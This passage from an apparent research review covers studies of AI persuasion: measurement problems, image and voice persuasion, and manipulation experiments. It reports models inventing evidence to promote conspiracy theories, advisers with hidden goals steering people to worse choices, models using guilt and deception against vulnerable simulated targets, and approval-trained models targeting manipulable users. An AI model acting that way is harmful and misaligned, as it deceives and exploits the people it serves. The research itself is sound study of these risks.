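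Robinson and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap between fluent rhetoric and logical strength. The formal rules are a doubtful measure of logic, because they don't require claims to be true or supported by the reasons given. A debater who never concedes can't lose, even by ignoring a decisive objection, so the rules penalize honest admissions of defeat. Developers train models to be agreeable, which could make them concede too readily. The models also judged whether they themselves had conceded, and Robinson and colleagues accept that a neutral judge might have reached different results.

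The formal result has one advantage over the ratings because it records an effect on the opponent rather than an onlooker's opinion of four turns. However, the opponents were defending assigned positions, and many pairs of debaters never met. Robinson and colleagues also did not test whether the difference between the rankings could be due to chance. The experiment shows that sounding persuasive and getting an opponent to concede are different achievements, but it is weak evidence that people reason better than models.

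### The same problem in experiments on people

Two measures of persuasion can be almost uncorrelated even when both come from real targets. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared fifteen combinations of model and conversation type. The correlation between a combination's effect on support for a petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. People's sense of having learned something correlated strongly with the change in support (0.87) but not with signing (−0.15). As with the eight strategies, the comparison could have missed a modest correlation.

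The finding that models out-persuade people in written conversation is more secure than any ranking of the models, because a large gap between models and people can remain even when a change of task reorders the models. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models had an advantage on all ten policy issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. Models also beat canvassers at raising donations.

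### What a score should report

A persuasion score should come with the task, the instructions, the target and the scoring method, because changing any of them can change how the models rank. It should also come with the share of attempts in which the model declined, either openly or by doing something else, and the success rate when it argued as asked. On the false-claim test, reporting that a model argued as asked in 36% of texts and succeeded in 91% of those is more informative than reporting an overall score of 33%.

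Dementaviciute and colleagues also recommend reporting general capability, checking results against human judgements, and using several tasks that match the risk in question. The results of those tasks should stay separate. A model that ranks first at honest argument and last at fraud has the same average rank as one that ranks in the middle on both, but the second is better at fraud, which matters to a bank worried about scams.

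## Persuasion with images and other media

The tests compared so far all use text, but a persuader can also use a picture, a voice or a video. Suppose a daughter wants to add a picture to her message to her father about a check-up. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, could judge whether a photograph of an old man driving would persuade him, explain why, or produce a better picture. If the father uses an AI agent to choose a clinic, an attractive photograph of the waiting room might also sway the agent.

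Research on "visual persuasion" covers whether models can recognise a persuasive image, explain why it persuades, and produce one for a given viewer, and whether images can sway models. Producing images is the most relevant to planning how to influence people. Recognising them matters too, because a model that can't tell which of its drafts is most persuasive could discard the best one. Explanations mainly help a person check the model's choice. Studies of whether images sway models measure how easily models are persuaded, not how well they persuade people.

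### Pictures for particular viewers

For *PVP*, researchers collected 28,454 images to support 596 pieces of advice, such as "Do not smoke". Each image follows one of nine strategies. Eight show a good or bad effect on the viewer's feelings, other people's feelings, how others see the viewer, or something else, such as health. The ninth shows that many people already follow the advice. GPT-4o wrote three reasons for each combination of advice and strategy. For each reason, the researchers generated one image with DALL-E and took another from a Google search, then discarded images that didn't convey the reason.

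Four people rated each picture from 0 to 10 for how strongly it motivated them to follow the advice. The 2,521 raters, all Korean, also answered questionnaires about their personality and values. Pictures of how bad the viewer would feel scored highest, averaging 5.83, and pictures of how badly others would see the viewer scored lowest, averaging 3.73. Average ratings for each piece of advice ranged from 1.70 for "Do squats" to 8.19 for slowing down near pedestrians. But each person rated pictures for only one piece of advice, so each of these two averages comes from about four people.

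The researchers trained a small Llama model to predict a viewer's rating from the advice, a description of the picture and the viewer's values. Including the values helped only a little. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.25 with the real ratings, compared with 0.23 for a version given no information about the viewer, and the typical error was 3.4 points instead of 3.8. No model could predict one person's rating perfectly, because people don't rate consistently.

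Three models then wrote image-generator prompts for pictures meant to persuade particular viewers, and the trained Llama model scored the prompts. A second Llama model, trained on the most highly rated pictures, averaged 4.77, ahead of GPT-4o mini (4.59) and GPT-4o (4.45). No viewer rated a finished picture. The second Llama model and the scorer were also versions of the same small model trained on the same data, so the second model may have learned what earns a high score rather than what motivates people. Because the scorer is so inaccurate, the 0.3-point lead over GPT-4o is very weak evidence about which model would be more persuasive.

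*CAP* (2024), a method for evaluating advertising images, has a similar weakness. One model describes the image in words, and another uses the description to score the image from 0 to 5 on qualities such as originality and fit with the intended audience. The score can't reflect any effect of the image that the description leaves out.

### Judging whether a picture persuades

In *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, Park and Kim (2025) asked models whether each of 562 pictures from PVP was persuasive. They kept only the clearest cases, which all four raters had scored either 0–2 or 8–10. The table shows GPT-5's answers, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

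| Raters' verdict | GPT-5 said persuasive | GPT-5 said unpersuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive (178 pictures) | 176 | 2 |
| Unpersuasive (384 pictures) | 169 | 215 |

GPT-5 recognised nearly all the persuasive pictures, but almost half of the pictures it called persuasive had not persuaded the raters. It was right in 69.6% of cases, compared with 68.3% for a program that called every picture unpersuasive. The other three models in the main comparison were right less often than such a program would be. Unlike the program, GPT-5 had some ability to tell persuasive pictures from unpersuasive ones.

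The models relied too much on whether a picture showed an object mentioned in the advice. This is a useful clue, because raters tended to prefer pictures that did. But among the unpersuasive pictures, GPT-5's odds of wrongly classifying one as persuasive were about twice as high when it showed such an object. Some of these errors may reflect the raters' preferences more than the picture. If four raters don't want to do squats, they will give even a good picture of squats a low score, and the model has no information about what they want.

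Telling the models which objects matched the advice slightly worsened overall results for all four. Describing one kind of cue, such as the presence of people, and telling the models to weigh it in context usually helped a little. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of a Qwen model from 55% to 68% but lowered that of Google's Gemma 3 from 64% to 51%.

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same shortcut in four smaller models. For the advice "Make coffee at home", one model called a picture of a kitchen persuasive because it contained a coffee machine, although three of the four raters had found the picture unpersuasive. The model treated the picture's subject as a reason to follow the advice. When Lee and colleagues asked the models to explain before answering, three of the four models became less accurate.

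They then trained the models on explanations written by larger models. Some of these explanations weighed evidence both for and against a picture being persuasive. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on persuasive and unpersuasive pictures, rose from 51–65% to 73–76%. Training on verdicts alone, without explanations, worked about as well.

### A correct verdict and a faithful explanation

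A model can give the right verdict with an explanation that played no part in reaching it. Lee and colleagues therefore tested the explanations in three ways. They checked whether the picture supports the explanation's claims and whether the verdict follows from the explanation. They also edited the picture to weaken the evidence the model had cited, and measured whether the model became less confident. For example, if a model calls a picture of a kitchen persuasive because the kitchen looks warm and inviting, its confidence should fall when the kitchen is edited to look cold and bare.

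Training on explanations raised the share of explanations that the picture supported from 62% to 79%. Verdicts also followed from the explanations more often. But the untrained models did best on the editing test. Although the trained models described the pictures better, the details they cited were less likely to affect their verdicts. One likely reason is that the larger models' explanations listed minor details along with important ones, and the trained models learned to do the same.

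These scores are approximate. The model that checked explanations against pictures agreed only moderately with people (a kappa of 0.42), mostly because it rejected explanations that people accepted. People also judged that about a quarter of the edits failed to change the picture's persuasiveness in the intended direction. Even so, if a model recommends the driving photograph and gives a sensible reason, the daughter can't assume that this reason produced the recommendation.

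### Models as the audience

Images can make models easier to persuade. In *MMPersuade*, Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how easily six vision-language models could be persuaded in 450 scenarios about shopping, personal behaviour and misinformation. The dataset contains 62,160 images and 4,756 videos. The persuader did not adapt to the models' replies, which made it easier to compare media. Messages with images or video persuaded the models more, or earlier in the conversation, than text alone. Part of the gain remained when a caption replaced the image, so some of the gain came from the added information. The researchers had also reworded the text to suit the images, which may have contributed.

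In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) studied how pictures affect AI agents that choose on a user's behalf. Nine models chose between pictures of products, houses, hotels or job candidates. An image editor changed features such as the lighting, background or clothing while keeping the main subject recognisable. Simply asking the editor to make a picture more appealing raised its chance of being chosen by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Repeated rounds of feedback and editing often raised it further. Asking a model to even out irrelevant visual differences before the agent chose reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

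### Pictures and video shown to people

Cherep and colleagues also showed the pictures to 154 people. Participants chose the original in about 30% of its comparisons, the version with a single simple edit in 56–62%, and the version edited over several rounds in 62–68%. Only one of the three methods for further editing clearly improved on the single edit. The experiment shows that models can produce pictures that change people's choices, but the pictures were not tailored to individual viewers. Some edits also changed more than the presentation. Better furniture makes a hotel room better, but a picture that adds furniture the real room doesn't have deceives the guest.

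*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people preferred AI-made advertisements to human-made ones 59.1% of the time. The advantage was largest for appeals to authority and to what other people do. Participants chose an advertisement less often when they recognised it as AI-made. The advertisements combined words and pictures, so the overall preference doesn't show how much the pictures contributed.

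MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a field experiment in which customers of an Indian retailer received one of three advertisements on WhatsApp. A video in which an AI-generated avatar spoke a personalised script had a click-through rate 9.4% higher than a personalised picture and 6.5% higher than a generic video. Personalisation could explain the lead over the generic video but not the lead over the picture, which was also personalised. The experiment recorded behaviour, but a click is a small step compared with a purchase.

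Video doesn't always have a stronger effect than text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared responses to scenarios about international relations presented as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text alone or a short text. The political scientists who ran the study expected the video to produce the strongest emotional responses, but it didn't.

PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, in which fake videos harmed politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake. One altered video made the American politician Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. The researchers chose the false message, so the experiment measures the effect of the medium rather than a model's ability to plan.

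### Persuasion by voice

When models speak, they should lose part of the advantage they have in writing, because they can't deliver information as quickly aloud. A typical message from the models in the contest with debaters would take about two minutes to say at an ordinary pace.

The one direct comparison with human speakers fits this prediction, but it dates from 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, as quoted by Willison (2024), reports tests of how the model's voice affected political opinions among more than 3,800 participants. Recorded clips of the AI voice had 78% of the effect of human clips, and live conversations with it had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. Current models may do better, but there appears to be no similar test of them.

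Newer experiments show that spoken conversations with a model can change opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in Britain rated whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The whole conversation averaged about 1,300 words, less than the combined length of five written messages in the debating contest.

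The researchers told the model which side to take but not to persuade anyone. Opinions moved 0.96 points towards the model's side when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but only 0.38 points when it argued that feminism had gone too far. With no assigned side, the model moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Frantzi and colleagues suggest that it argued better for the side it already leaned towards. When arguing "not far enough", it addressed the stated reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed, compared with only 25% when arguing "too far". They also accept that good arguments for "too far" may be scarcer.

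Participants rated the model about equally persuasive whichever side it took, although its effects differed by side. They rated it more persuasive when it flattered them or avoided real disagreement, but this behaviour did not predict changes in opinion. The test was weak because at least 87% of the conversations in every group contained this behaviour.

A voice can affect persuasion when it conflicts with what listeners expect. *The Sound of Persuasion* randomly assigned male or female voices to AI agents that had identical instructions and spoke by telephone with 4,300 people about political topics. The two were equally persuasive overall, but female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clash with stereotypes about women. Male voices had no such disadvantage. A strategy that suits the target can therefore still be less persuasive because of who seems to be speaking.

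None of these experiments shows whether speech is more persuasive than text. Moore and colleagues tested both and found that each changed opinions more than a control conversation, but only 24 people used audio, and they could also read a transcript. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) compares how a talking avatar and a text chatbot affect environmental attitudes. The avatar adds a face, a synthetic voice and spoken replies all at once, so the comparison can't show which of them matters.

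### Planning from a photograph

No published study appears to have tested whether a model can plan a persuasion strategy from a photograph of a person or place. For instance, the daughter might upload a picture of her father's hallway that shows car keys on a hook and an unopened letter from the clinic. A model that only names objects might recommend the driving argument because of the keys. A better planner might ask about the letter, because a father who is afraid of its contents needs a different approach from one who forgot to open it.

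Researchers could give a model the photograph, a written description of it, or neither, and then test the resulting strategies on people. Including the description would help separate how useful the information is from how well the model can find it in the photograph. PVP can't test this because it supplies the viewer's values from a questionnaire and the advice as text.

Researchers also don't appear to have tested whether pictures tailored to each viewer's values persuade that viewer more than the best general picture does. The WhatsApp experiment comes closest, but it compared its personalised advertisements only with each other and with one generic video.

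## Harmful manipulation: what models can do and what they are willing to do

Persuasion can do harm through its process or its outcome, and researchers who study harmful manipulation measure the two separately. Separate measures let an evaluator count manipulative messages that failed as well as honest advice that ended badly.

Developers can check a model's messages for manipulation before they release it, whereas harm to users appears only later. Counting manipulative messages would be enough if they reliably changed minds, and the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues tested whether they do.

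### Policy, finance and health in three countries

The study consisted of nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants had at least five exchanges with the model or, in the comparison group, read the one-sided cards. The model always had a hidden goal, and for some participants it also had instructions to use manipulative cues.

In the policy experiments, participants rated a national policy. They could then agree to sign a petition and give up part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask to see a financial adviser and invest a further bonus in the strategy they had chosen. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one of which was stronger but more likely to cause side effects.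 They could then ask for a health adviser and trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. Participants learned only afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, so during the experiments they believed real money was at stake.

A belief counted as flipped if a participant who started on the side opposite the model's crossed the midpoint of the scale. It counted as strengthened if a participant who was neutral or already leaned the model's way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The percentages below come from the published counts.

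| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: agreed to sign | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
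| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had the largest effect in finance, where it also got more people to risk their bonus. On policy, it changed beliefs and won more signatures, but the rise in donations could be due to chance. On health, it did not detectably change what people did. There, the version with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

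Some of the difference between domains comes from the cards. The health cards looked like reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to improve on them. On health, participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because its safeguards made it cautious. In finance, a conversation may simply have explained the unfamiliar funds better than a card could.

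Results for India differed significantly from those for Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American results were often similar. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take an action or commit money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Because these comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, they show that responses to the whole task differed by country, but not that the model had more influence in one country than another.

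### Did manipulative cues predict the outcome?

A model judge searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and hostility towards another group. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal. But the instruction to manipulate raised the share of flipped beliefs on policy only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could be due to chance.

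Individual cues had mixed associations with the outcomes. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those with hostility towards another group or doubts about institutions and the media. The analysis was exploratory and can't show causation. For example, a model might appeal to fear because the other person is already resisting. The cue counts are also rough, since the judge correctly classified 95% of clear examples but only 57% of difficult ones.

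Counting cues is therefore a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. The study also can't show how much of the change in belief was due to manipulation, because the model could also use sound arguments. No group talked to a model that argued openly for its side, so the study can't isolate the effect of hiding the goal.

Other evidence suggests that a hidden goal can do more damage when it favours a plainly worse choice. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so a company that relied on satisfaction ratings would not have noticed a problem.

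### Kinds of deception

In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,360 arguments written by language models into eight deceptive strategies. These include invented or selective evidence, misuse of authority, emotional manipulation, and exploiting uncertainty, which shifts the burden of proof to anyone who disagrees. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote new arguments that each used one strategy. Each of the 602 participants read ten arguments, half against their own view, on subjects such as lab-grown meat and drone registration. A comparison group read accurate arguments.

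Only two strategies clearly changed opinions more than accurate arguments did: using invented or selective evidence, and exploiting uncertainty. Both did so only when the argument opposed the reader's view. In those cases, invented or selective evidence moved readers in the intended direction 70% of the time. A combination of three strategies did no better than the strongest one alone. The study used only one text for each strategy, topic and side, so some of these differences may come from the particular texts.

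Readers who knew little about a topic were easier to mislead, especially with these two strategies. In a separate exercise, ten people thought aloud as they read. Some distrusted a statistic but accepted the story it supported. One found a figure absurdly high but still thought the claim could be true. Readers who spot a false number may therefore still believe the conclusion it supports.

Yeo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues on AI explanations of whether news was true. Deceptive explanations made people believe misinformation more than they did without AI help, and had a stronger effect than truthful ones.

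### Conspiracy theories and the instruction to be accurate

Models can increase people's belief in conspiracy theories about as well as they can reduce it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about (a belief rating between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale) and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it.

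In one experiment, researchers allowed the standard version of GPT-4o to invent evidence as it argued for or against a theory that each participant had chosen and half believed. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it, but the difference in size could be due to chance. Participants rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for the theory. The model may have seemed more cooperative when it agreed with them.

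However, large changes were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the largest experiment with GPT-4o, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the AI might have misled them, and a new conversation rebutted each false claim. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant who was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour went up to 99%, then down to 10% after the correction. Conditions were ideal because the correction came within minutes and addressed exactly what the person had heard, whereas someone misled outside an experiment may never learn of it.

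In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect when arguing against them was almost unchanged at 11.0 points. The participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the earlier experiment, but a difference between the groups would probably have changed both effects.

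The instruction worked partly by making the model switch sides. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not really try and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, its effect on belief was still 64% of the usual size, even though it made few false claims. It could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them.

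An instruction to be accurate also protects people only if whoever writes the model's instructions chooses to include it. A propagandist would leave it out, and the remaining safeguard would be the model's tendency to refuse.

### Which models agree to try

Kowal and colleagues measured this reluctance with the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation. It has 600 topics in six equal groups: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control, and acts that nearly everyone considers wrong, such as human trafficking. The researchers told ten models to persuade a simulated user who started out strongly opposed. Another model labelled whether each reply attempted to persuade, and its labels matched the majority label of three researchers 84% of the time.

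All ten models argued for the harmless facts and opinions whenever asked. On the most harmful topics, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user in most of their first replies, and Claude Opus 4 did so in around 30%. Claude Sonnet 4 and a small Llama model almost always refused. Whether a model refused could also depend on the crime. GPT-4.1 refused to promote human trafficking but tried to persuade users on more than 15% of the topics about physical violence.

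Weakening GPT-4o's safeguards nearly eliminated its refusals on these topics, but it made little difference in the conspiracy experiments, where the standard model already complied almost every time.

The labelling model could not reliably grade how hard a persuader was trying, so a weak paragraph in favour of violence counts the same as a skilful one.

All of these models are now old, and willingness can change quickly. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) report that they told Google about their findings and that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics.

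Costello and colleagues got newer results in their last experiment, which tested four models with their ordinary safeguards on 1,272 people. They again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they told each model to promote the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
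| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 refused outright in 16% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others, so people came to believe it less. A capable model can therefore stick to the truth even when instructed to mislead. Among the three models that complied, Claude was the most persuasive even though it made the fewest false claims.

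Caution on one task doesn't guarantee caution on another. The Claude models were among the more reluctant in the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, but Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories almost every time. In the comparison of nine tests, refusals by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 distorted the rankings. A developer would want to see those refusals in a test of safety, but they came on particular tasks and don't guarantee that the models would refuse others.

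Participants in the last conspiracy experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people who would post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the models argued against it, but rose by no more than 9 points when they argued for it, even with the models that complied. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, though no one in the experiment actually posted anything.

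### Unethical tactics within a task

A model that refuses harmful requests may still use unethical methods to pursue an acceptable goal. PersuSafety, the test introduced in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, measures both refusal and the methods used. OpenAI's o1 wrote scenarios and people removed the implausible ones, leaving 472 with a harmful goal, such as a financial scam, and 100 with a neutral goal. One model then tried to persuade another over at most 15 turns. Finally, people checked whether the persuader had refused, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the persuader's use of 15 unethical strategies from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The strategies fall into four groups: emotional manipulation, deception, coercive control and exploitation of vulnerability. They include threats, so the test covers more than manipulation.

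Most of the eight models accepted many of the harmful tasks, and they most often used deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most tasks, but on those it accepted, it used unethical tactics more than most of the other models.

That comparison is flawed because the researchers scored each model only on the harmful tasks it accepted, so Claude's score comes from a different and smaller set of tasks. Claude was also the judge. The results on neutral goals are better evidence, because a model has little reason to refuse those tasks. On them, Claude averaged 1.29 for manipulative emotional appeals, compared with 0.47 for a small Llama model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests evidently doesn't ensure that it behaves well once it has accepted one.

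### Knowing a target's weakness

The researchers also gave each simulated target one of five personalities: emotionally sensitive, conflict-averse, gullible, anxious or resilient. The persuader had information about the target's vulnerabilities in some conversations but not in others.

Models used more unethical tactics when they had this information, even for neutral goals. Claude's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for making the target feel guilty rose from 0.70 to 1.28. The choice of tactic also depended on the target. When pursuing harmful goals, GPT-4o scored 1.80 for emotional appeals to emotionally sensitive targets and 1.12 for resilient ones.

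A persuader may take a weakness mentioned in its instructions as a hint to use it, so the result doesn't show that models look for weaknesses on their own. It is still worrying, because a company could easily put a customer's profile into a model's instructions without meaning any harm. Putting the persuader under pressure, such as a deadline or a penalty for failure, had little effect by comparison, raising GPT-4o's average score across all tactics from 0.24 to 0.29.

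There is much less evidence that exploiting the weakness worked. Another model scored how persuasive the conversations were, and all four persuaders did worst against resilient targets, which is unsurprising because the researchers had told those targets to resist. The paper doesn't report whether persuaders with information about the vulnerabilities were more successful than those without it.

### How much of targeted planning anyone has shown

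The fear about targeted planning is that a model could find someone's weakness, choose an approach that exploits it, adapt to the person's replies and keep going until they give in. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, and most of the existing evidence comes from simulated targets.

The evidence that models can profile their targets is weak. PersuSafety gave the model the target's weakness, and in MindGames o3 rarely found out what its target wanted when it wasn't shown this at the start. But a model may not need to investigate, because people volunteer a great deal about themselves. In the conspiracy experiments, the model began with the participant's own account of the theory. People who use a chatbot for advice may tell it about their debts, illnesses or loneliness without being asked.

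PersuSafety shows models choosing tactics to suit a known weakness, but only with simulated targets. *CogManip* (2026), which tests models in 1,000 scenarios, also uses simulated users and cautions that they may lack real people's emotional swings and ways of resisting. Training may encourage models to target vulnerable people. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Williams and colleagues found that models trained to earn users' approval learned to target the users most open to manipulation.

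Experiments have found that people who know little about a topic are easier to influence. Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. Age and politics made no reliable difference. But the models in these experiments did not choose their targets and had no information about these traits. Personal data had only a small effect in the 19-model project, which is some reassurance about ordinary persuasion. But that data covered things like age, party and opinions, so the result may not apply when a model exploits a person's fear or addiction.

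Models adapt to what real people say, since they answer objections in live conversations, but the manipulation studies don't measure how much this helps them.

The experiments provide little evidence about persistent attempts at persuasion. Participants in the conspiracy studies typically sent four or five messages over five to ten minutes. When Kowal and colleagues extended their simulated conversations to ten turns, the models made fewer persuasion attempts in later turns because the conversations drifted to other subjects. Those models had no memory of earlier conversations and no plan to resume, so the result is weak evidence about how an assistant that talks to the same person every day would behave.

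Nobody appears to have tested all four steps together on real people. Researchers could do so ethically by assigning participants a harmless weakness. In a bargaining game, for example, some players could secretly lose money every minute. The researchers could then record whether the model identifies who is in a hurry, whether it starts to stall, and how much more it gets from those players than a model that never looks for the weakness.

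## From experiments to influence in the world

In nearly all the experiments on people, the researchers recruited and paid the participants, who then had to read the message or hold the conversation. A political campaign, a company or a foreign government has to find its own audience. Concluding from the experiments that language models will have great influence in the world requires four premises.

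1. Language models change the minds of people who talk with them.
2. Persuaders can reach the people they want to influence, and those people will engage.
3. The change lasts and survives opposing messages.
4. The whole effort costs less than existing methods.
5. Therefore language models will give persuaders much more influence than they have now.

The premise that models change minds in conversation has the best support, since they have beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet only matched campaign advertisements, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed the advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The other premises are harder to establish, because an experiment that assigns people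 to a conversation doesn't test whether they would have had it otherwise.

### Getting people to talk

A strategy that depends on a ten-minute conversation can work only if the target agrees to have one. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, researchers on the 19-model project raise this problem, noting that models persuade best when people stay engaged with dense arguments, which may be the hardest condition to achieve outside an experiment.

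Researchers at Yale ran Facebook advertisements that offered people a dollar to discuss politics with an AI. The advertisements went to 8,000 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) exchanged at least two rounds of messages, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 that had chatbots text voters, record what they cared about and sometimes try to change their minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that one campaign reported replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10–20% kept the conversation going for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Conversations in the experiments were much shorter than an hour, though,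 so some people who stopped sooner may also have talked long enough to be persuaded. The reply rate should also be compared with the rate for texts from volunteers. If that is equally low, the campaign loses no replies by using a chatbot and saves the volunteers' time.

Some people may ignore these messages because they dislike the idea of a machine canvassing them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in Britain and the United States to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. The researchers varied whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade, and whether it used a person or a chatbot. In both countries, people found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined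 to avoid the campaign in future. Outreach that openly aimed to persuade drew the same objections.

However, the chatbot did not clearly reduce people's stated willingness to take part. This is only weak evidence that they would actually take part, because agreeing to an imaginary conversation takes less effort than answering a real text.

People who ignore a campaign's chatbot may still bring up politics with an assistant they already use, so whoever controls that assistant doesn't have to recruit them. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that political conversations were a small but regular part of three collections of conversations with AI, and were longer on average than other conversations.

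### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much influence such an assistant might have. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups, all of which used a chatbot over eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second, a comparison group, used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but each participant afterwards had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

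Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a two-choice question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The groups did not receive the same amount of persuasion, so the difference doesn't show that openness makes an argument stronger. An open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot could argue only when the user raised the subject. Someone who used it for recipes and work emails would have seen no arguments. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot that argues only when its topic comes up has little effect on the average user. It is much weaker evidence about the effect on users who often discuss economic policy. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is also hard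 to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a fair criticism of anyone who applies the 21-point figure to the whole population. But the experiment tested only one policy and one restrained method. A company could also have its assistant introduce the topic, choose which news to summarise, or favour one side on many policies at once.

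Hidden influence may be stronger when users are about to make a choice and ask for help with it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either an ordinary search engine or a conversational model. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling participants. They report that persuasion by the models nearly tripled how often people picked a sponsored book. Someone choosing between unfamiliar books has no opinion to defend and has asked for a recommendation, so this result probably doesn't carry over to settled political views. For the same reason, the small effect on economic policy doesn't show that shoppers are hard to influence.

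Campaigns can also try to influence assistants they don't control. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research on how chatbots answered questions about candidates in the midterms. When asked about the Senate race in Georgia, the chatbots repeatedly cited Democrat Jon Ossoff's detailed, clearly labelled web pages. The research measured which pages the chatbots used but didn't measure whether their answers changed anyone's vote.

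### What remains after rivals reply

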